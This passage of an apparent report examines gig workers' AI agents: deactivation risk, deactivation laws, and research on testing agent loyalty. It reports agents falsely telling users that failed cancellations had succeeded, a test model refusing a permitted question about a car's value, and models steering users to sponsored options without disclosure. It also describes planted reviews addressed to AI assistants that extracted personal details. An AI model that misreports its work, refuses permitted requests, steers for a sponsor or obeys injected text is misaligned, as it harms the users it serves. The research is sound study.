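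The same caution applies to appeals. Of the 154 respondents who appealed to Uber, 95% were still deactivated, as were 98% of the 86 who appealed to Lyft. But the Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber partly funds, told Wishnia that it got more than 4,000 New York drivers reinstated in a year, or 90% of the cases it opened. Uber couldn't confirm the number. Both sets of figures may be accurate, because a driver with a late vehicle inspection can get back to work by having the inspection done, while a driver falsely accused by a passenger has no such remedy.

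Permanent deactivation is fairly uncommon by the companies' own figures. Uber said fewer than 2% of its New York drivers were permanently deactivated in the first half of 2025. Lebowitz (2026), in *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections*, reports rates in the past year of about 5% for Instacart and 2.9% for Amazon's delivery service, Flex, or about 600 Instacart workers and 2,100 Flex workers in New York.

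Some deactivated drivers in Chicago may never have appealed, and others may have lost a good case, so the very low reinstatement rate that Walk-Morris reports doesn't mean that almost all of them deserved to lose their accounts.

Some deactivations are mistakes. *Uber deactivation blunder* (Knowles and Green, 2026) reports that a Chicago-area driver lost income after her temporary licence was wrongly marked as fraudulent. Uber said AI wasn't responsible. In Seattle, Drivers Union's *2021 Annual Narrative Report* found that background checks were at first the most common cause of unwarranted deactivations. In a typical case, an accident that wasn't the driver's fault still appeared on their record.

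Mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. University of Washington researchers reviewed 1,420 cases from Seattle's resolution centre and found that platforms deactivated white drivers and drivers of colour at similar rates, but reactivated drivers of colour more often. They inferred that platforms more often deactivated drivers of colour over problems that could be resolved. Lyft objected that the study ignored other ways of getting an account back, according to The Columbian.

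All of this evidence concerns human workers. No platform or provider appears to have published how often workers lose their accounts for using an agent, which a worker would need to know before installing one.

### When an agent is worth the risk

Suppose an agent adds £60 a week to a courier's earnings. Losing the account would cost £4,800 before the courier found equal income, for example £600 a week for eight weeks. If p is the extra chance each week that using the agent leads to deactivation, the agent is worth using only if

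60 > p × 4,800

so p must be below 1.25%. Only the extra chance counts, because the courier could lose the account over a customer's complaint with or without an agent.

| Extra weekly chance of deactivation | Average weekly cost | Agent's net weekly value | Chance that the agent costs the courier the account within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | £0.96 | £59.04 | 1% |
| 0.1% | £4.80 | £55.20 | 5% |
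| 1.25% | £60 | £0 | 48% |
| 3% | £144 | −£84 | 79% |

At the break-even point, the courier has almost an even chance of losing the account within a year. Few people with rent to pay would take that risk for no average gain. For a courier with no savings, the loss also includes the cost of borrowing. If that raised the loss to £6,000, the limit would fall to 1% a week.

These limits are high compared with the ordinary risk of deactivation. Uber's figure of under 2% in six months averages less than 0.08% a week, so an agent that doubled it would cost the courier less than £4 a week. But that average is a poor guide for a driver Lyft has already caught using a banned app. If a warning meant the weekly risk had risen to 3%, a loyal agent should tell the driver to stop using it on Lyft.

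The driver may be able to keep part of the agent. Suppose £45 of the weekly £60 comes from colouring offers green or red, and £15 from declining the red ones automatically. If the automatic refusals add half a percentage point to the weekly risk of deactivation, they cost an average of £24 a week, which is more than the £15 they bring in, and the driver would do better to decline by hand.

### Who pays if the agent gets its user deactivated

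The agent's provider has much less to lose from a deactivation than the worker, who loses wages. At Mystro's subscription price, a driver who loses an account and cancels costs the app's maker less than $230 a year, and the maker keeps the fees it has already collected.

An honest provider therefore has to disclose the risk before a worker connects an account. It should say which platforms forbid the agent, which features they are likely to detect and how many users have lost their accounts. It should also warn users as soon as a platform begins threatening them. GigU's assurance that nobody had lost an account for using its app would be more convincing if it also said how many users it had checked, because a driver who loses an account may delete the app without telling the company.

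A provider could collect useful evidence in a week. If it followed 240 randomly chosen users for that time and none lost an account, it could be about 95% confident that the weekly risk of losing one was below 1.25%. But that result would quickly go out of date if the platform changed its policy.

The provider could also offer to cover the loss. With an extra risk of 0.02% a week, cover would cost about £4 a month for each courier, before administration. But a platform that learns to detect an app can deactivate everyone using it at once. If 10,000 couriers lost their accounts, the provider would owe £48 million.

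### Why an agent may become too cautious

An agent can also try to protect the account by taking jobs its user would rather refuse. Suppose declining a job raises the chance of deactivation by 0.1 percentage points. Declining then costs the courier £4.80 on average, so a loyal agent should accept a job that pays up to £4.80 less than the courier's time is worth. If the agent wrongly puts the increase at one percentage point, it will accept jobs that pay up to £48 less, which includes almost any job. If declining carries no risk, as Uber says of its US drivers, the agent should ignore deactivation when it judges an offer.

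The agent can't easily find out which figure is right. It might refuse some offers to learn whether refusals slow down later ones, but experimenting that way here could get the courier's account deactivated. It would have to rely on the platform's published policy or on the records of other users, some of whom lost their accounts.

Providers have their own reason to make agents overcautious. A driver is likely to blame the agent for a lost account but may never notice taking an extra bad trip every night.

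Human drivers already describe this pressure. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, reports that almost 80% of Chicago's app-based drivers felt unsafe at least once a month in 2021 and 2022. It argues that fear of deactivation left drivers little choice over which rides to accept. This explanation comes from an advocacy group and concerns people deciding for themselves. But an agent that used only the formula above could also accept dangerous trips, because it would treat them as merely badly paid.

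The driver should be able to set limits that the agent keeps even when breaking them would make deactivation less likely, such as never accepting a trip after ten hours of driving. But some limits, such as avoiding certain streets, could put the driver's account at risk and discriminate against the people who live there. Rideshare Drivers United, a California drivers' group, alleges that Uber forbids drivers to decline rides because of the customer's location or a service animal, according to JURIST's *California ride-share driver group sues Uber*.

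### Seattle's ordinance

Seattle has one of the strongest deactivation laws in force. Since January 2025, the law has required large delivery platforms to publish their grounds for deactivation, which must be reasonably related to safe and efficient operations. Platforms must normally investigate, give 14 days' notice and hand over the records they reviewed, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards. They must also be able to show that the worker more likely than not broke the policy. The notice and investigation rules don't apply to egregious misconduct.

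Seattle's Office of Labor Standards said in March 2026 (*App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge by Uber*) that 249 workers had asked about the law. Its staff had helped more than 30 get reactivated and made companies repeat the process in more than 20 cases. The law has helped some people, but these figures don't show what share of wrongly deactivated couriers it reached.

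For now, Seattle can enforce only the procedure for deactivating workers. Its Office of Labor Standards can't investigate before June 2027 whether a platform had a permissible reason, according to the office's *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*. Until then, a worker who disputes the reason has to challenge the deactivation with the company, ideally within 90 days, and then sue.

Uber and Instacart tried to block the ordinance, arguing that it was vague and violated their right to free speech. In March 2026, a Ninth Circuit panel sided with the city. The companies sought a rehearing, which Seattle opposed, according to Law360's *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling*.

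The city's summaries of the ordinance don't mention agents, but a courier who lost an account for using one could cite the ordinance to contest the decision. An app that only reads the screen and colour-codes offers has little to do with safety, and the platform would have to produce evidence that the courier used the app. The platform would have a better case against an agent that held the courier's password. No court appears to have tested either argument.

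### New York's two laws

New York City passed separate laws for ride-hailing drivers and delivery workers. Local Law 52, for drivers, would require platforms to have just cause or a genuine economic reason to deactivate a driver, and to give 14 days' notice. In July 2026, a week before the law was due to take effect, a federal judge blocked it while the companies' lawsuits continue. Wiessner (2026), in *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice Before Firing*, reports that the judge thought the law probably interfered too severely with the platforms' contracts in order to benefit a narrow class of drivers. Unions have asked an appeals court to revive the law, according to Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*.

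Even if the unions win, the law may not help drivers who use agents. *NYC Council Introduction 276* (2024), as summarized on intro.nyc, would still let platforms deactivate drivers immediately for account sharing or fraud. This exception makes sense when a driver lends an account to a stranger, but Uber could argue that a driver who gives Mystro a password is also sharing an account and can be deactivated without notice.

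Local Law 34, for delivery workers, is due to take effect in January 2027. It would require a reason for each deactivation, gradual discipline and an independent appeal. Uber, Instacart and Amazon sued to block it on 28 October. Instacart argues that even limited details could let a worker identify the customer who complained, and Uber argues that explaining its fraud decisions would help couriers evade detection.

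Both concerns are reasonable, but Uber's position would leave some honest couriers unable to defend themselves. If Uber's software wrongly flagged an agent's login as fraud, the courier might never learn that the agent was the cause. Uber could tell the courier about a login from an unfamiliar device without explaining everything else its software checks.

### Proposition 22 and Uber's own changes

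California's Proposition 22 requires platforms to offer deactivated drivers an appeal. In April 2026, Rideshare Drivers United sued Uber, alleging that it provides no meaningful appeals process and terminates drivers for reasons not in their contracts. The group wants the court to declare that Uber can no longer treat drivers as independent contractors under Proposition 22. Uber says it has a clear appeals process, according to Avedian.

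A victory could make appeals fairer, but it wouldn't give drivers a right to use an agent. Uber could list unauthorised automation in the contract as a ground for termination. Employee status wouldn't give them that right either, since employers can also forbid software.

Avedian's newsletter attributes the 2026 changes mostly to laws and lawsuits rather than to new rules at Uber. In June 2025, Uber began showing drivers a banner for seven days after a complaint. Wishnia gives the example of a message saying that a rider had reported inappropriate personal questions on a certain date. The driver can then give their side in an online form. The banner and form may prevent some unfair deactivations over complaints, but they wouldn't warn a driver that Uber's software had detected an agent.

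### The Dutch rulings on automated dismissal

Dutch courts have examined whether a person really makes deactivation decisions. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by drivers from the UK and Portugal whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. The GDPR's limits on automated decisions therefore applied, and Uber had to explain how it had reached the dismissals. Later that year, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply fully.

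An explanation could show a driver that an agent's behaviour had set off a fraud alert, but it wouldn't restore the account. A platform could still satisfy the GDPR by having someone properly examine the evidence before dismissing the driver for using an agent. The EU's Platform Work Directive has the same limit.

A simple rule would close much of this gap. A platform that objects to an agent should have to disconnect the agent before deactivating the worker. Lyft did roughly this in 2019, when it blocked Mystro from its app. In the courier example, losing the agent costs £60 a week, while losing the account costs £4,800. Platforms could still act immediately against real fraud.

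### How an agent can help with an appeal

An agent should start preparing for an appeal long before any deactivation, because a deactivated driver may lose access to the app's trip history. It can save each offer, the route, the messages and the time of any cancellation. If a customer says an order never arrived, the agent can find the delivery photo and location record within seconds.

A worker's agent can also read the deactivation notice and work out what to do next. According to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*, the state requires ride-hailing platforms to name the policy the driver broke and, for a temporary deactivation, say how to fix the problem. An agent could spot an expired insurance certificate and help the driver send a new one the same day. In Seattle, it could track the 90 days for challenging a deactivation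 and the 14 days after which the courier can sue.

Drivers who speak little English may benefit most from an agent's help. In a survey of California drivers by the Asian Law Caucus, 86% of those who didn't speak English had experienced some form of deactivation, compared with 61% of fluent speakers. The survey doesn't show that language caused the difference, but an agent could at least translate the deactivation notice and the driver's reply. It should let the driver check the reply before sending it, because Lyft typically allows only one formal appeal and an invented detail could ruin it.

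Data access requests are usually too slow for that appeal. A courier losing £600 a week would lose about £2,600 while waiting the usual month for a reply. The agent should send the request immediately but appeal with the records it already has, and keep the platform's data for a later complaint or lawsuit. Seattle's couriers are better placed, because Uber states in its notice that they can see any records it relied on to justify the deactivation.

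Records can't settle every dispute. One driver in the New York survey said that a passenger who had vomited in the car accused him of sexual harassment after he stopped and asked her to throw up outside. An agent could show where and when the car stopped, but not what either of them said. A dashcam might show that, but without one, the driver needs a reviewer who will listen to both people.

An agent's logs can also hurt the driver. If the platform's terms prohibit using the agent, the logs are proof that the driver broke those terms. The agent should warn the driver of this before sending the logs, and it shouldn't write an appeal that falsely denies its own involvement. The agent's provider may have a different interest from the driver's, since an appeal that blames the agent for an accidental double booking is bad publicity for the provider. The driver then needs help from someone independent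 of both the platform and the provider. In Washington State, the Driver Resource Center can represent drivers in appeals, and a law that Illinois passed in August 2026 gives drivers there a path to union representation.

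## How an agent's loyalty can be designed and tested

A driver who contests a deactivation can seek help from someone independent of the agent's provider, but nobody independent monitors the agent's everyday choices. Researchers have therefore set up artificial conflicts of interest to see whom AI models favour.

### Whom models favour when a sponsor pays

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 AI models instructions from an invented booking company. The instructions encouraged the models to favour airlines that paid the company commission, but didn't require them to. Most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%.

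On average, the models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64% of the time) than to those who seemed poor (49%). A work agent might also steer some workers more than others, so a test with only one invented worker could miss the steering.

Telling the models to act only in the customer's interest didn't reliably help. Many recommended the sponsored flight less often but didn't stop, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time. A provider therefore can't assume that such an instruction will make an agent loyal. The request for a table in *Just Ask for a Table* worked much better, perhaps because it told the models what to do and not just whom to serve, though it was tested on mostly different models.

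In another experiment, customers asked to book a particular flight that had no sponsor. The models often brought up a sponsored alternative, and on average they did not disclose the sponsorship in 65% of those cases. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) argues that an accurate and balanced answer can still steer a user towards what a company wants to sell. Checking an agent's statements for errors would miss this kind of steering.

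Pressure from a website may have less effect than pressure from the agent's own operator. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on a simulated booking site. When the site moved a more expensive option to the top and labelled it "Sponsored" and "Best match for you", the agents chose it 12% of the time, up from 11%. However, Liu's simulated user told the agents to choose the cheapest suitable option, and the models differed from those Wu and colleagues tested.

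Research cited in *Ads for Agents* (2026) similarly found that agents, which are usually reluctant to choose items labelled "Sponsored", become less so when their instructions say they work for a booking platform. A work agent's provider may therefore be able to steer it more easily through its instructions than a labour platform can with labels.

There is less evidence on whether agents favour their own makers. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) used a word-association test and found that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each associated positive words with its own name more than with competitors' names. But no published test appears to have checked whether a work agent favours jobs on its provider's own platform.

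### What a provider can build in

A provider that charges workers a flat subscription earns no commission, but it can save money by having its agent search less. A provider that takes a share of earnings would benefit from wider searches, but also from longer hours. If it takes 5% from a courier who earns £15 an hour, it gets £22.50 from a 30-hour week and £37.50 from a 50-hour week, so it would gain from an agent that kept suggesting one more delivery.

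Advertising could make the agent free. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) suggests that websites could share advertising revenue with the companies that run AI agents, so that those companies have a reason to show adverts. A job site that did this would be paying the agent's provider to show sponsored jobs. A free agent would save a GigU subscriber about $1.60 a week, so one job a week that paid $2 less would more than cancel the saving.

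Keeping a worker's records on the worker's phone would stop the provider from selling them, but the provider also couldn't combine couriers' records to learn how long they wait at each restaurant. As a compromise, the phone could send the restaurant's name and the length of the wait, without the courier's name or pay.

The agent itself can also give data away. In one of Liu's tests, the booking form had fields for two "recommended" details that the service didn't need. The share of runs in which agents sent an unnecessary detail rose from 2.4% to 58%. In 24% of runs, they sent something sensitive, such as a Social Security number or a health condition. A job application could likewise list current salary as a recommended detail. The worker could keep the salary from the agent, but would then have to type it in whenever an employer had a good reason to ask.

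A freelancer's agent needs to know the freelancer's lowest rate and hide it from clients. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, trained small models against an AI opponent and cut leaks of exploitable information by 31 to 44 percentage points in single exchanges, but a real client can keep asking. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, built a test of 75 longer conversations in which another party presses the agent for information or concessions. The test also penalises agents that refuse their own user's reasonable requests, since an agent could keep every secret by refusing to talk.

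A provider's instructions normally outrank the user's. In a loyal design, the provider's instructions would cover only the law, safety and how the software works, and the worker's would determine which jobs to take. The provider could publish its instructions so outsiders could check them, but competitors could then copy them and platforms could look for weaknesses in them.

The agent should treat text from a platform or client as information, never as a command. Liu planted reviews on the booking site that were addressed to AI assistants. When a review asked for two personal details, at least one reached the seller in 41% of runs, compared with 0.7% without the review. A client could try the same thing by writing in a job description that AI assistants must state the applicant's lowest rate.

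Liu also tried a filter that removed reviews, banners, promotional labels and optional form fields before the agent saw the page. With one model, the filter cut the share of runs with unnecessary disclosures from 8.8% to 0.3%, but the share of fully successful runs rose by only 5 points. On a freelance site, such a filter would also hide reviews warning that a client pays late. An agent that treats text as information can still be misled if the text is false. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that invented cues attached to worse options could mislead even capable models, including in recruitment scenarios.

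An agent doesn't need to interrupt the worker for approval at every step. Liu wrote a simple rule-based agent that completed every task correctly without asking an unnecessary question. Another that asked before every step also completed every task correctly, but averaged 2.12 unnecessary questions per task. The best AI model succeeded only 82% of the time, and in 22% of ordinary runs across all the models, the agent shared a detail that the user had asked to approve first.

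A provider could use ordinary code to block a bid, a contract or the release of certain data until the worker approves it. That would suit a freelancer with a day to answer a client, but a driver with 15 seconds to answer an offer would have to approve most choices in advance by setting rules.

### What to record when an agent declines a job

A worker can't detect steering from accepted jobs alone, because the agent may have turned down a better one. This invented record shows what an agent could log after declining a delivery.

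| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Offer | Platform A, Friday 20:14, £7.50 for 3.1 miles |
| Estimated costs | 90p |
| Estimated time | 26 minutes, including 9 at the restaurant |
| Basis for the restaurant wait | 40 pick-ups there in the past month |
| Extra wait for the next job | 4 minutes |
| Usual value of the courier's time | £14.40 an hour, or £7.20 for 30 minutes |
| Decision | Declined, because £6.60 after costs is less than £7.20 |
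| Next job accepted | Platform B, 20:21, £7.10 after costs for 29 minutes |
| Payments to the provider | 20p from platform B, nothing from platform A |
| Software | Agent version and the courier's settings at the time |

The decision follows from the figures, but the provider earned 20p because of it. If the agent had estimated the restaurant wait at 6 minutes, the delivery would have used time worth £6.48, and the agent should have accepted it. A provider could therefore steer couriers away from platform A by exaggerating its waits, while still using a fair formula. An auditor could detect this by comparing hundreds of estimates with the actual waits on each platform.

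Because these records reveal the lowest pay a courier will take, they should stay on the courier's phone and have a deletion date.

The record should include the platform's confirmation of what happened. Liu had agents try to cancel subscriptions on a site that put obstacles in their way. The agent failed to cancel in 440 runs, and told the user it had succeeded in 184 of those. A freelancer whose agent made that mistake with a paid Upwork plan would keep being charged.

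### Putting the worker's interests into the agent

An agent can measure pay after costs and waiting time, but it has to ask the worker which hours they want to work. Suppose a courier works 30 hours a week and earns £12 an hour after costs in the daytime and £18 in the evening. The courier wants to spend evenings with their children but has only told the agent to maximise weekly income. The agent books five four-hour evening shifts and ten daytime hours, which pay £480 instead of the £360 the courier would earn working only in the daytime. This follows the instruction, but the courier loses five evenings with their children for an extra £120.

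The agent should have asked how much an evening was worth to the courier. Moving four hours' work from the daytime to the evening earns an extra £24. If the courier would want at least £40 to give up a school night but only £15 to give up a Friday, the agent should book only Friday evening. The courier would then earn £384.

AI models may struggle with such trade-offs. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which studied models choosing for travellers, warns that they can reduce a decision to a rule about a single attribute. An agent might treat a preference for free evenings as an absolute ban on evening work, or ignore it. A provider could test this by gradually raising evening pay in a simulation to see whether the agent starts booking school nights at about £40 extra.

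Workers also change their minds. When Liu's simulated user was undecided about a requirement and had asked the agent to check before booking, the models checked only 46% of the time.

An agent should keep safety limits, such as a cap on driving hours, fixed whatever the fare, but it can often put a monetary value on a worker's long-term standing. If a rushed job has a 5% chance of a bad review that would cost a freelancer £200 in later work, the agent should count that risk as a £10 cost.

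An agent may know what its user wants and still negotiate a poor outcome for them. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* gave agents scores showing how much a user liked each time slot in their calendar, then had the agents arrange meetings with another person's agent. They almost always booked a meeting, but often at a time the user liked less than other available times. When the agents negotiated purchases, they usually agreed to a price near the worst the user would accept.

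These agents had no incentive to do badly, so a tester who looked only at results could mistake incompetence for disloyalty. Microsoft therefore also scored how carefully each agent worked, such as whether it gathered information and made counter-offers. In the purchasing tasks, GPT-4.1 was careless and got a poor deal 95% of the time. The other three models negotiated carefully in about 90% of tasks and still got poor deals.

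### Loyal Agent Evals

Stanford University and Consumer Reports are working together on tests of agents' loyalty. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* page describes plans for a neutral service that would rate agents and test their loyalty in simulations. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* argues that a loyal system includes the organisation running the agent, and that the organisation's rules should put users first.

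The most detailed result so far is a set of tests that Stanford commissioned and Greenwood published in April 2026 in *Loyal Agent Evals*. Greenwood's model contract turns a provider's duties into behaviour a tester can observe. A separate file records what the user has authorised, such as purchases of up to $200 from approved sellers. The duties are to act on requests within that authority, put the user's interests first, act with care, obey limits and disclose conflicts. The agent must also give the user a chance to confirm or correct a transaction.

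The tests consist of 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and seven about businesses. In one, the agent must recommend a television while its provider gets a 3% commission on certain sales. Seven rule-based scorers check for specific behaviour, such as asking the user to confirm a purchase, and an AI judge compares the whole response with the expected one.

Greenwood tried the tests on GPT-4o mini, a small older model, with the duties and authorisations in its instructions. The model offered a chance to confirm in every case where the scorer checked for one. The AI judge passed it on 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business scenarios. In each consumer scenario it failed, the agent refused to do something it should have done. For example, when asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, it replied that its authority covered only transactions. A driver's agent with the same fault might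 decline permitted trips because it was unsure of its authority.

The results are weak evidence about conflicts of interest, because that scorer had something to check in only three scenarios. The agent passed all three, but an agent that gave in to a commission 60% of the time would still pass all three about once in 16 attempts. In one of the three, the agent was supposed to disclose any links to sellers and didn't do so explicitly. Greenwood corrected an earlier version of the scorer that awarded passes when a scenario contained no sign of a commission.

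Greenwood also acknowledges that the scenarios don't cover long conversations, hostile instructions or the effects of a model's training, and that nobody has measured how much the AI judge's scores vary between runs. Most of the scenarios concern shopping and business compliance, so a version for workers would need scenarios about job offers, bids and shifts.

### Testing an agent with and without a commission

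A test for steering needs far more than three choices. Suppose a tester gives an agent 400 choices between a job on platform A and one on platform B. The agent makes each choice twice, once when neither platform pays the agent's provider and once when A pays the provider a commission. The agent picks A 50% of the time without the commission and 58% of the time with it.

The gap is 8 percentage points. If the 800 runs are independent, the standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is

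√(0.50 × 0.50 / 400 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 400) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 points. A gap this large in either direction would occur only about 2% of the time if the commission had no effect. That is evidence of steering, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 15 points.

The tester can learn more by looking at which choices changed. If 52 choices switched from B to A and 20 switched from A to B, the gap is still 8 points, but the standard error falls to about 2.1 points. The tester should then have B pay the commission instead. If the agent now leans towards B, the commission is probably the cause.

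The jobs also have to differ in pay, or the steering will appear to cost the worker nothing. If each of the 32 extra jobs on A paid £1.50 less than the alternative, the worker would lose £48 over the 400 choices. Reliably detecting a smaller shift, such as 2 points, would take roughly 10,000 choices under each condition if the runs were independent.

A faulty test can make a disloyal agent look safe. *Just Ask for a Table* reports a sponsored-recommendation rate of 4.7% in its first repeat of the flight experiment, although the original results implied about 65%. The rate was low because the AI judge had run out of space before giving its verdicts. A test that records which job the agent picks doesn't need a judge.

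Telling an agent about a commission tests only one way of steering it. A provider could instead write the preference into ordinary code, or train the model on choices that favour a sponsor. An outside tester could look for such steering by comparing the agent's choices before and after a real commission began. The tester could make the same comparison for an agent whose provider had no such deal, to check whether something else had changed at the same time.

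The paired test also misses jobs that never reach the final choice. If the agent's search has already dropped B's best job, A may be the right pick from the two jobs that remain. A tester could put known jobs on a simulated platform and check which ones the agent finds. That would reveal a provider's filtering, but not the jobs that a real platform hides from the worker.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines how an agent's questions can also steer a worker. An agent could favor a sponsor whose jobs are all close to the worker's home by asking about travel and never mentioning pay. A test that gave the agent the worker's preferences in advance would miss this.

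Asking workers whether they are satisfied may not reveal steering either. *Selective Elicitation* describes experiments in which 2,012 people chose e-books, some sponsored. A persuasive chatbot led many more people to choose sponsored books than search results did. But when the researchers offered people $1 in place of the book, they found no significant sign that the chatbot's users valued their books less. The steering may have done little harm, or people may not have noticed what they had missed.

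An agent can also change after it passes a test. Wu and colleagues' results implied that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight about 71% of the time. *Just Ask for a Table* later found a rate of 45%, and suggests that OpenAI had changed the model without changing its name. That change helped users, but the next one might not. A certificate should name the exact version of the model and the provider's instructions, and lapse when either changes. Testers should also use ordinary accounts and not warn the provider, so that it can't give them special treatment.

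### Who should run the tests

Providers can see their whole system and test each update before releasing it. Testing also costs them less than it costs anyone else, but they can keep bad results to themselves.

An independent certifier has less reason than an agent's provider to hide a failure. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* describes an April 2025 workshop at which the organisation's head of innovation, Ben Moskowitz, called for organisations like his to help develop standard tests. Consumer Reports has long experience of testing products, but it is also investing in research on personal AI agents and could end up judging competitors of an agent it had helped to build. If certifiers are commercial, a provider that expects to fail can hire a more lenient one. A regulator could prevent this by assigning certifiers at random and paying them from a fee on all providers.

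A regulator could also demand contracts, payment records and logs that outside testers cannot see, but it would probably be slower. If it tested each agent once a year and a provider updated its agent every week, most updates would go untested.

Unions can test agents with their members' real offers, which work better than invented ones, and can notice when an agent's choices change. But they can't see what platforms pay the provider, and a union that ran its own agent would have an interest in criticising other agents. A regulator could still use the union's records to decide what to investigate. If the share of jobs that an agent took from platform A jumped from 50% to 58% in one week, the regulator could demand to know whether A had started paying the provider.
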